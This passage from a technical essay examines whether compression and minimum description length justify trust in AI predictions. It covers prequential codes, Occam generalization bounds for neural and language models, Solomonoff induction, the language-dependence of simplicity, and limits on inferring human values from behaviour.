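The two differ when a network memorizes. Suppose someone replaces the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, drawn uniformly from the ten classes. Earlier labels carry no information about the next one, so a sensible network gives each class probability 1/10 and needs $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits per label, or 166,096 bits in total. An overconfident network needs more. With many more passes over the same data, the network can memorize every label, and its loss on them falls to almost zero. On fresh random labels it can still do no better than 3.32 bits each. The table compares this with the earlier ten symbols, assuming they came from a coin with a true probability of 0.8.

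| Bits | Ten coin tosses | 50,000 random labels, memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential code length | 8.95 | 166,096 |
| Same data under the final model | 7.22 | about 0 |
| Fresh data under the final model | 7.22 | 166,096 |
| Regret | 1.73 | about 166,096 |
| Excess description length | 1.73 | about 0 |

Both figures for the random labels are right. Anyone with the photographs and the trained network can recover all 50,000 labels, so the network must contain 166,096 bits of information about them, which is what regret measures. Excess description length counts only information that helps predict new data from the same source, so it excludes these bits, which don't help label a new photograph.

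Memorization does not compress the labels either, since the total is still 166,096 bits. Blier and Ollivier prove that no other method is likely to do noticeably better, because random labels are as incompressible as fair coin tosses.

Excess description length can also be negative. Suppose memorizing has made the network overconfident, so that it gives some class 90% probability on every new photograph. Encoding random labels then takes an average of 5.86 bits each, or about 293,000 bits for 50,000 labels. If the network still gave every class equal probability during the first pass, the excess description length is about −127,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected value is never negative for a training procedure whose steps do not, on average, worsen performance on new data, and they interpret a negative value as a sign that training has damaged generalization.

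### Deep networks compress their labels

Blier and Ollivier were the first to show that large modern networks compress their training labels well even when the total includes the bits used while they are still learning. For CIFAR-10, they encoded the first ten labels without a model and then trained the network on them. To save computing time, they retrained it only when the number of labels had doubled, up to 40,960. They did the same for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits.

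They compared the result with the variational code, the usual choice in deep learning since Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied the idea to neural networks in 1993. The variational code resembles a two-part code, but the sender specifies each parameter as a probability distribution instead of an exact value. The broader the distribution, the fewer bits the sender needs.

| Code | MNIST labels (thousand bits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 labels (thousand bits) | Test accuracy |
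|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The prequential code was about one-sixth as long as the variational code on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10. This surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training directly minimizes the length of the variational code, while the networks used for the prequential code were trained in the ordinary way. They left the reason as an open problem. The networks that predict best would seem to be poor compressors if they were judged only by the variational code. With the prequential code, short descriptions go together with accurate predictions, which the argument from compression to trustworthy AI depends on.

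### The catch-up phenomenon

Because a prequential code adds up losses from the start, a model that learns slowly can have a longer code than one that learns fast but ends up predicting worse. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this the catch-up phenomenon. They encoded Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* character by character with two simple models. One predicts each character from the character before it, and the other from the two before it. The second model has many more probabilities to learn, and after 100,000 characters its code was 40,000 bits longer. From then on it predicted better, but its code remained longer until about character 310,000. For those 210,000 characters, choosing the model with the shorter code so far would have meant choosing the worse predictor.

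They let the code switch models partway by defining a mixture over all possible sequences of models and switching points. This adds little to the code length, since naming one position among 310,000 takes about 18 bits, far fewer than the 40,000-bit deficit that switching avoids.

Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR-10 network predicted better than chance after about 1,000 labels, but it had made such confident mistakes before then that its total code length only dropped below that of the no-model code at 5,000. Letting the sender choose the best of four models for each block of labels cut the code from 45,300 bits to 34,600. Specifying these choices for all thirteen blocks takes only 26 bits.

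However, switching makes the result harder to interpret. Bornschein, Chiappa and colleagues (2021), in *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks*, object that the shorter length applies to a particular pattern of switches and not to any one type of network. They prefer to correct the overconfidence directly, by adjusting a single number that makes all of a network's predictions more or less extreme.

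In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) trained one network continuously, replaying earlier examples, instead of retraining from scratch for each block. They tested the network on each new batch, then used that batch to adjust the network's confidence, and only then trained on it. This reduced the description length of the CIFAR-10 labels to 31,900 bits without any switching.

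They also found a case where the early losses are useful. They made 100,000 images by overlaying three handwritten digits, one in red, one in green and one in blue, with the red digit as the label. One network saw only the red channel, another saw red and green, and a third saw all three. After full training, their losses on held-out images gave no clear reason to prefer any of them, but the red-only network's code length was about 430 bits shorter. The other two had needed hundreds of extra bits over roughly the first 2,000 images, while they were still learning to ignore the irrelevant digits.

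So early losses can help identify the model with the right structure, as with the coloured digits, or obscure which model predicts better in the end, as with *Dorian Gray*. The coloured-digit networks ended up predicting equally well, so they differed only in how much each had to learn. The two models of Wilde's novel ended up predicting differently well, and the total code length combines the better model's higher early losses with its lower later ones. A short prequential code is evidence of fast learning and good prediction combined, and the whole learning curve is needed to tell how much each contributed.

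### Whose learning algorithm?

A prequential code charges for the data given a learning algorithm, but the algorithm itself comes free. This would let the memorization trick back in. A "learning algorithm" that already contained the CIFAR-10 labels could predict each of them with certainty from the start, and its code length would be zero. The full description length is therefore

$$L(D) = L(M) + L_{\text{preq}}(D \mid M),$$

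where $M$, according to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024), includes the network design, the starting parameters, the optimizer and everything else needed to make the predictions.

For a network that starts from random parameters, $M$ is a short training program, and leaving it out makes little difference. But people choose training programs because they work. Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR-10 network followed a design already published for CIFAR-10, so the choice of design may have carried some information about that dataset. The problem is much larger for a network that starts from pretrained parameters, since these can carry a lot of information about the new data.

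The choice of algorithm also greatly affects the measured length. When Bornschein and colleagues added three training techniques to one type of network, its code for the CIFAR-10 labels fell from 46,700 bits to 33,600. A fast learning rate can make early predictions worse and the final model better, so two procedures can rank differently by code length than by final loss. On CIFAR-100, one type of network misclassified 32.0% of test images after training for the shortest code and 28.1% after conventional training.

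The order of the data also affects the code length, although it made no difference with Laplace's rule. A network trained on all the cats before any dogs will need many bits to encode the first dogs, and may then get worse at predicting cats. Donoway and colleagues recommend comparing code lengths only under the same order, or averaging over several orders. If the data is shuffled randomly, the order adds noise to the measurement but no systematic error.

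### Training a learner to give short codes

If the code length depends on the learning algorithm, one can search for an algorithm that makes it short. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual way of training sequence models performs this search.

A sequence model can process a small dataset as a series of examples, each an input followed by its label, and predict each label from the examples before it. Its parameters stay fixed during this process, so they act as the learning algorithm. The "trained model" exists only in the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from the examples so far. The sum of the losses over the series is exactly the prequential code length of the dataset. Ordinary training lowers this sum across many datasets, so it adjusts the parameters toward an algorithm that learns new tasks in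 few bits. The datasets need to be varied because the parameters could memorize a single one.

To test whether this favors simple solutions, the experimenters trained transformers with two different objectives. One version predicted the label of a new input, as usual. The other predicted the label of an input that had already appeared, so it minimized only the error on examples it had seen. Both had to condense the examples into a short summary before predicting, so that the second could not just look up the answer. The tasks were fitting straight-line relationships, fitting sums of sine waves, and a version of the board game Mastermind, in which a player deduces a hidden code from the scores of random guesses.

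On unseen tasks of the same types, the version trained on new inputs predicted better when it had few examples, and the gap was wider for harder tasks. With many examples, the two did equally well. In a separate test on noisy data from simple curves, the version trained on old inputs fitted needlessly wiggly curves, while the version trained on new inputs stayed close to the true shape. The comparison isolates the effect of scoring predictions on items the model has not yet seen, which is the defining feature of a prequential code. It does not show that training on new inputs, the usual method, is better than its real rivals, because nobody trains sequence models on old inputs in practice.

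A more realistic comparison is with the standard method, training a new network on each task by gradient descent. Elmoznino and colleagues found that this did worse than the sequence model with few examples, but caught up when given more and, on Mastermind, overtook it. They suggest that a single pass through a fixed network is too little computation to fit a large set of examples well.

The guarantee also covers only the average over the training tasks. On the game Mastermind, GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model from 2023, had a longer code than a much smaller transformer trained on the game. It also did worse than a baseline that ignored the guesses and predicted each score from how often it had come up so far.

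## What a short description guarantees about more data of the same kind

The argument's second premise is that a short code for the data seen so far means success on more data of the same kind. A theorem called the Occam bound comes close to this. If a hypothesis, such as a rule for labelling photographs, has a short description and makes few errors on the training data, it will probably make few errors on new data from the same source.

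The bound accounts for rules that fit the data by luck. If someone picks one rule in advance and tests it on many examples, its error rate on them will be close to its true error rate. But if a learner tries a billion rules and keeps the one that fits best, that rule may fit only by luck. Few rules have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits well by luck.

### The Occam bound

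Before seeing any data, choose a prefix code that gives each hypothesis $h$ a description of $L(h)$ bits. Then draw $m$ training examples independently from the source. The derivation has four steps:

1. For a single hypothesis, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities.
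2. Choose a total probability of failure, $\delta$, and allot the share $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$ to each hypothesis. Each extra bit of description halves the share.
3. Set $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ equal to the share and solve for $\varepsilon$. This gives each hypothesis its own margin, which is wider for longer descriptions.
4. Add up the shares. By the Kraft inequality the numbers $2^{-L(h)}$ sum to at most 1, so the chance that any hypothesis at all exceeds its margin is at most $\delta$.

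So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

This holds for all hypotheses at once, so it holds for whichever one the learner picks after seeing the data, regardless of the method used to pick it.

If a hypothesis has a description of 10,000 bits (about 200 words of plain text) and $\delta$ is 0.01, the margin is 5.9 percentage points with a million training examples and 26 with 50,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples or a description a quarter as long. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a million, for greater certainty, hardly changes the margin.

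The bound gives no guarantee for memorization, as it should. A hypothesis needs about $m$ bits to memorize $m$ random yes-or-no labels, which makes the margin 59 points and allows an error rate worse than guessing. But a long description doesn't imply poor performance. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters and 50,000 examples, the margin is nearly 1,500 points, yet networks of that size can classify new photographs very well. A useful guarantee for such a network requires a much shorter description of it.

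The derivation assumes that the examples are drawn independently. If the 50,000 examples are 1,000 photographs with 50 copies of each, then $m$ is 1,000, and the margin for the 10,000-bit hypothesis is over 180 percentage points. The test error in the formula is the error on further draws from the same source, so the bound does not cover data from a different source.

### Bounds for language models

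The Occam bound is hard to apply to language models for two reasons. Hoeffding's inequality needs a loss with an upper limit, and log loss has none. Researchers cap the loss by mixing a little of the uniform distribution over the vocabulary into the model's predictions. Language models also have so many parameters that $L$ is enormous, so they must be compressed well. Otherwise the bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing better than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

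The tightest bounds so far come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. A prequential code is far too long to be useful as $L$, because it spells out the whole training text. The new method avoids this by training a "student" model on text that the student generates itself:

1. The student generates many candidate batches of text, using pseudorandom numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
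2. A "teacher" model, trained on real text, selects one candidate by a rule that makes the selected batches follow the teacher's own distribution.
3. The sender transmits only the number of the selected candidate.
4. The receiver regenerates that candidate, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

The number takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, so the message is short where the two nearly agree. The selection would take far too long in practice, but the bound only requires that the code exists. The experimenters could calculate the code's length without sending anything.

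An application of this to web text used single characters as tokens. For a student with 247 million parameters, the expected loss was provably at most 0.26 nats (0.38 bits) per character above the training loss. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the 96 possible characters gives a loss of 6.6 bits per character. Larger students needed fewer bits of description to reach the same loss, so the guarantee improved with size. It covers only the student, not a model trained on real text in the ordinary way.

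Suppose the source wrote the next token again at every position in the training text, each time following the original context. The bound limits the average loss on these redrawn tokens. It does not extend to the new contexts in new documents, even if the documents are of the same kind.

The same restriction applies to two earlier papers. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) compressed the Pythia family of open language models by rounding each parameter to 4 bits. In a worked example with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, they get a gap of about 1.8 nats per token, which means the model might give new tokens, on average, only a sixth of the probability it gave to training tokens. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024)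 obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for models used in practice, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for any large language model, and these bounds cover new documents. They treat each document as one example, which makes $m$ much smaller and requires extreme compression. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models whose parameters could vary only in a small set of directions. The resulting model often produced ungrammatical text. An ordinary model of the same size predicted far better, but its bound of 70.8 bits per token was useless.

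| Paper | Compressed model | Covers | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Student, 247 million parameters | Redrawn characters | Training loss + 0.38 | 6.6 |
| Finzi and colleagues | Worked example, 3 bits per parameter | Redrawn tokens | Training loss + 2.6 | 15.6 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters at 2 bits | Redrawn tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
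| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters at 2 bits | Redrawn tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 type, 124 million parameters | New documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |

The larger Llama model predicts better but has a worse guarantee, because it has ten times as many parameters and, with each rounded to 2 bits, a description ten times as long.

The 2024 paper also tested what models lose when they are compressed. The experimenters trained some GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions, and others on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the parameters more coarsely, the models forgot the random sequences much faster than the patterned ones. This fits the idea behind the bounds, that a short description keeps regularities but loses memorized details.

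The Occam bound works for any score with a limited range, so it can apply to reinforcement learning, where the training objective is not a code length. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. They treated the original model as given and counted only the bits needed to describe the change in its parameters. To keep that description short, they first trained a teacher without tight limits, then trained a student to imitate it with a very compact update. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

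The guarantee requires the original model to be independent of the training tasks, because the code must be fixed before anyone draws the data. Some of the question sets, such as MMLU and ARC, had been public for years before Qwen3.5-4B came out. If its pretraining included any of them, the guarantee does not strictly hold for the corresponding domains.

### Regret and the generalization gap

Regret, the prequential code length minus the code length under the final model, also links compression to generalization. Yang and colleagues proved that, under a certain condition, average regret is at least the length of the trained parameters in an ideal code.

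The full prequential code needs no such condition, because the receiver can reconstruct the parameters from it. Regret is smaller than the length of the full code by the final model's loss on the training labels, and the condition is meant to cover this difference.

They call it interpolation-genericity:

$$Q_\theta(Y \mid X) \ge T(Y \mid X, \theta).$$

The left side is the probability that the trained network gives to its own training labels $Y$, given the photographs $X$. The right side is the probability of those labels given that training ended at exactly the parameters $\theta$. Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when many different sets of labels lead to the same parameters. But with millions of finely graded parameters, changing one label would usually change at least one parameter. The parameters would then determine the labels, making the right side 1. A network with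 any remaining loss gives its labels a probability below 1, so the condition would fail. This matters little if the remaining loss is tiny, because the inequality between regret and description length can fail by at most that loss.

The experiments tested whether regret tracks the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training and test data. They used 540 networks of three depths, trained on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images with different batch sizes and strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Among networks with training accuracy above 85%, regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the gap, whether the gap was measured in loss or in error rate. A standard estimate of how much information the parameters hold about the training data had a correlation of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error rate. The best competing measure, which also uses the network's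 internal activations, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72. On CIFAR-100, with 99 networks, the correlations for regret were again above 0.9.

However, part of the correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined. Regret per image is the average loss on training images before the network has trained on them, minus the final training loss. The gap in loss is the average loss on test images, minus the same final training loss. Images the network has not yet trained on work much like a test set. Blier and Ollivier already noted that a short prequential code requires good generalization from earlier to later data. So the result shows that performance on upcoming data during training predicts performance on new data afterwards. This is useful because it requires no separate test set, but it is less surprising than a link between the gap and the size of a model's description would be.

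Yang and colleagues also derive bounds on test error from regret, but these guarantee nothing. The bounds assume a random split of a pool of examples into $m$ for training and $n$ for testing. The ideal code depends on which examples are in the training set, so the description must also specify which of the $\binom{m+n}{m}$ possible splits was used. For CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, specifying the split takes about 39,000 bits.

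Consider the worst possible outcome, a network that labels every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. Only one split puts all the errors in the test set, so a random split does this with probability $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. The bound for deterministic training rules out an outcome only if its probability under a random split is below

$$\frac{\delta}{2\binom{m+n}{m}}\; 2^{-2\,\mathbb{E}[R]/\delta},$$

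where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the expected regret. This threshold is always lower than $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$, even if the regret is zero, so the bound never rules out the worst outcome. The same is true when the network makes some training errors.

Their other bound, for training with leftover randomness, has the same problem at zero training error. It could rule out a completely wrong test set only if its right-hand side were below $\ln\frac{m+n}{m}$. But the term for the split alone is $\frac1m \ln\binom{m+n}{m}$, which is at least that large because $\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \left(\frac{m+n}{m}\right)^m$. So the evidence that regret is related to generalization comes from the correlation, not the bounds.

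### When every hypothesis is wrong

The Occam bound holds even under misspecification, when the true source is not among the hypotheses. But choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description, as MDL recommends, can then select a suboptimal one, and more data may not help. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) gives the standard example of this failure.

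In a version with round numbers, a learner has to predict a yes-or-no label from an endless list of yes-or-no features. Each hypothesis is that the label equals one particular feature, except for random errors at a constant rate. In reality, the first feature matches the label 90% of the time. Every other feature matches the label on "easy" examples, which are 60% of the total, and is an independent coin flip on the remaining "hard" ones, so it matches 80% of the time overall. No hypothesis is true, because the features together reveal which examples are easy, and no hypothesis uses this information.

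Suppose the learner has $n$ training examples. Naming the first feature takes very few bits, and encoding the labels with it takes 0.47 bits per example, the entropy of a 10% error rate. But at least one of the first $2^{0.4n}$ or so features is likely to match the label on every hard example too, by chance. Naming that feature takes about $0.4n$ bits, or 0.40 bits per example, and encoding the labels with it takes almost no more. Since 0.40 is less than 0.47, MDL picks that feature over the first. With more data, MDL picks a different chance match further down the list, which is still wrong on 20% of new examples.

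A Bayesian learner, which averages over hypotheses in proportion to their plausibility, does no better. It averages over many lucky features, so it is almost certain about easy examples and evenly divided on hard ones. It also encodes the labels in about 0.40 bits each and gets 20% of new ones wrong. It compresses the labels better than the first feature does, on both old and new data, but makes twice as many errors. The short code therefore carries over to more data of the same kind when measured by log loss, but it is misleading about the error rate.

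A learner that minimized the Occam bound would choose correctly. With enough data, the bound for the first feature approaches 10%, while the bound for a lucky feature stays near 37% because its description grows as fast as the data. MDL and the Occam bound both penalize long descriptions, but at different rates.

If the true source is among the hypotheses, results such as Solomonoff's convergence theorem guarantee that a Bayesian learner's predictions approach the true probabilities. No neural network exactly matches the source of human writing, so we can't assume this guarantee applies to language models. The counterexample depends on an endless supply of lucky features, though, and doesn't show that real networks fail this way.

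Grünwald's later remedy, known as safe Bayes, gives the data less weight relative to the prior. It multiplies the description length of the data given the hypothesis by a factor $\eta$ below 1. With $\eta = 1/2$, the first feature's total in the example falls to 0.23 bits per example, while every other feature's stays above 0.3, so the learner chooses the first. To find a suitable $\eta$, the method tries several values. It goes through the data in order and checks how well single hypotheses, drawn at random according to the learner's current weights, predict the next item. Scoring single hypotheses reveals the problem because each lucky feature predicts new hard examples badly and only their average predicts well. However, a learner with a smaller $\eta$ needs more data to reach the same confidence, even when one of its hypotheses is true.

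## What counts as simple, and whether the simplest hypothesis is true

The Occam bound is tighter for hypotheses with shorter descriptions under any prefix code, as long as someone fixed the code before seeing the data. A different code would make different hypotheses short, and the bound would still hold. The bound therefore can't support the argument's third premise, that the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is true. That premise needs a non-arbitrary measure of simplicity and a reason to think that hypotheses that are simple by that measure tend to be true. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed such a measure, and Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on it.

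### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

Here $U$ is a programming language that can express any computation, and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since most strings do not compress. The first million binary digits of π look as patternless as coin tosses, but their complexity is low because a short program can calculate them.

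The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c.$$

This holds because we can write an interpreter for $V$ in the language $U$ and put it in front of the shortest $V$ program for $x$. The result is a $U$ program for $x$, and the interpreter's length does not depend on $x$.

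But the constant can be enormous, because for any string, someone can design a language in which the one-symbol program "0" prints it. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that if we fix two languages first and then let a sequence grow, the difference in complexity per symbol approaches zero, but if we fix the sequence first and then choose the languages, the difference can be as large as we like.

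No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a 50,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then use it to search all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. But no program that short can print such a string, because a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

### Solomonoff's prior and his theorem

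Solomonoff's prior gives a string the probability that a computer would print it if someone fed the computer coin tosses as its program:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The sum leaves out programs that only add unneeded bits to a shorter one. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The predicted probability that $b$ follows $x$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$.

Suppose that we have seen 0101 and only two programs fit. One, 20 bits long, prints 01 forever. The other, 24 bits long, prints 0101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the prediction is a 0 with probability 16/17, or 94%. If a 0 does come next, the longer program drops out. (Some programs stop printing partway, so the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to less than 1. There are ways to correct for this.)

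Let $\mu$ be the true source, which may be random, and suppose that a program can compute its probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictor's total extra loss is limited, however long the sequence:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log_2 \frac{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{M(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right] \le K(\mu),$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the source, up to a constant that depends on the language. The proof takes two lines. The prior is equivalent to a weighted average over sources, in which $\mu$ has a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so $M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every $x$. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

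$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu).$$

This is the same arithmetic as in the nine-coin example, where a learner who gives each coin a weight of 1/9 needs at most 3.17 more bits than it would using the best coin alone.

If the shortest program for the source has 1,000 bits, the predictor's total extra loss over an infinite sequence is at most about 1,000 bits on average. Its expected extra loss on a symbol can therefore exceed 0.1 bits at most about 10,000 times on average, so its probabilities for the next symbol are nearly always close to the true ones.

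The theorem is about predictions along the sequence that actually occurs, so it does not imply that the predictor has found the sequence's cause. Suppose the sequence records, minute by minute, whether a lamp is lit, and the lamp's switch stays on all year. Under one hypothesis the switch controls the lamp, and under another the switch is a dummy. Both assign the same probabilities to the record, so more data of this kind would not favor either. Their predictions differ only about what would happen if someone turned the switch off.

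### Simplicity depends on the language

Marcus Hutter, who developed a theory of artificial intelligence from Solomonoff's work, describes Occam's razor in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as the key concept for solving induction problems. The argument for the razor is roughly that Kolmogorov complexity measures simplicity objectively, and that Solomonoff's predictor, which favors what is simple by that measure, provably converges to the truth in nearly every case. On this argument, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, so we should believe the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

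The history of astronomy shows how the simplicity of a hypothesis can depend on the language used to describe it. Ancient astronomers described a planet's motion with epicycles, which are circles whose centres move along other circles. This description is short in the language of ruler-and-compass geometry, with a few numbers for each circle. The correct motion, around an ellipse, takes a long description in that language because matching it exactly requires an endless series of circles. A language that includes calculus can describe the motion briefly, using the law of gravitation and the planets' starting positions and speeds.

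The philosopher Sven Neth gives a smaller example in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), where the task is to predict what follows a long run of zeros. In the programming language Python, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But a language with different basic operations can reverse this, and a Solomonoff predictor based on that language would expect a one after the tenth zero. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue" shows the same dependence on language. Something is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed, so every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" is the shorter hypothesis only in a language that has a word for green and must define grue.

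Defenders reply that the choice of language eventually stops mattering, because any two Solomonoff predictors converge on the same predictions, with probability 1, as data accumulate. In practice, the constant may also be small compared with the data. An interpreter for one common programming language written in another might take a million bits, while language models learn from trillions of bits of text.

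This reply works for the total code length, but a difference of a million bits can change which hypothesis counts as simpler on many individual questions. The hypotheses that emeralds are green and that they are grue might differ by only 50 bits, so a change of language within that million-bit limit could easily make grue the simpler one. More text settles the matter only if it contains evidence on which the two hypotheses disagree, and Goodman defined grue so that they agree on everything observed so far.

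Solomonoff searched for an objective choice of language for a long time. He eventually accepted the choice as an unavoidable, subjective piece of prior information, according to *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016).

Neth adds that the convergence reply conflicts with the usual answer to another problem. No program can compute Solomonoff's predictor, so its advocates propose computable approximations, for instance by limiting how long each program may run. But every computable predictor fails completely on some computable sequence. A simple program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and always writing down a symbol to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. Encoding the sequence with that predictor then takes at least one bit per symbol, however long the sequence continues. Hilary Putnam used this diagonal argument in 1963 against the idea of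 a universal method of induction.

If two approximations miss different patterns, they may never agree. Requiring all acceptable approximations to miss the same patterns would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid. So we can't rely on convergence to make the choice of language harmless when we use approximations.

### Is the justification circular?

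Sterkenburg raises a more basic objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on a language. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian predictors that average over all "effective" sources, with effective weights. A source is effective if a program can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below. Preferring short programs is therefore equivalent to assuming that the source is effective. Sterkenburg concludes that "we got out what we put in", because the convergence theorem makes the same assumption about the world.

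The proof of the theorem supports him. The bound is minus the logarithm of the weight that the predictor gave to the true source, and it holds for any weights. Someone could weight the nine coins by the alphabetical order of their owners' names, and the predictions would still converge on the best coin, because any nonzero weight on the true source is enough to guarantee convergence.

The coin tosses in the definition of $M$ can also be replaced. If the computer is fed tosses of a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, a program's weight depends on how many 1s it contains as well as on its length. Sterkenburg notes that, with a suitable choice of programming languages, this produces exactly the same class of predictors. It is hard to see how short length could explain the predictors' success if they can be described without it.

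One defence is that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. There are infinitely many hypotheses and their weights can add up to at most 1, so if we list them from short to long, the weights must eventually become tiny. This is correct, but it is also true of any other order, including one that puts a million complicated hypotheses before the first simple one.

A stronger defence drops the assumption about the world. The inequality in the proof holds for every sequence if we read $\mu$ as a rival predictor instead of the true source. So Solomonoff's predictor does at most a constant number of bits worse than any computable predictor. Since we can only build computable predictors, Solomonoff's seems to be the best we could hope for. Sterkenburg found this defence promising in 2016. By 2026 he had concluded that it fails, because Solomonoff's predictor is not computable and so isn't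 a method anyone could use. Enlarging the class of permitted methods to include it doesn't help, since a version of Putnam's argument applies to each larger class.

Solomonoff thought the theory could serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg answers that this gives almost no guidance, because any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal language and time limit.

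### The simplest hypothesis may still be improbable

Even if we accept Solomonoff's weights, it doesn't follow that the simplest hypothesis is probably true, because the others can together outweigh it. Suppose one program of 20 bits fits the data and so do 1,000 programs of 25 bits. Each longer program has 1/32 the weight of the short one, but together they have about 31 times its weight. The short program is the most probable single hypothesis, but its probability is only about 3%. Solomonoff's predictor averages over all the programs, so the theorem about it doesn't directly support picking the shortest.

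The link between simplicity and probability can also be weaker in systems less powerful than a universal computer. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines systems in which some simple outputs are rare. In one of them, a type of machine with a small fixed memory, complexity predicted which outputs were more probable with only 63% accuracy. This was still better than guessing, but the paper concludes that the argument for preferring simple hypotheses is "somewhat weakened".

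### Values and mistakes

Even with a perfect predictor, we may not be able to single out the explanation we want. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at losing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can hardly tell such explanations apart by their simplicity.

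They consider an AI that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Call this behavior $\pi$. The AI tries to split it into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person values, and a planner $p$, which turns values into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$. The trouble is that these pairs fit too:

- **No values.** The reward is always zero, and the planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.
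- **Perfect rationality.** The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Perfect irrationality.** The reward is the negative of the previous one, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

None of these is much more complex than the simplest pair that fits, because any pair that fits can generate $\pi$ with one extra step, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the three.

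The same trick can reverse any sensible pair of planner $p$ and reward $R$. The planner $-p$ does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative, so $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives exactly the same behavior as $p$ applied to $R$. Describing the two minus signs takes only a few bits, so a person's values and their exact opposite have nearly the same complexity. More observations can't distinguish them, because the AI already has a complete description of what the person would do.

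Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the three above. A sensible pair has to specify which behavior counts as a mistake. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within the same person on different occasions. Identifying mistakes therefore seems to require information beyond the behavior itself.

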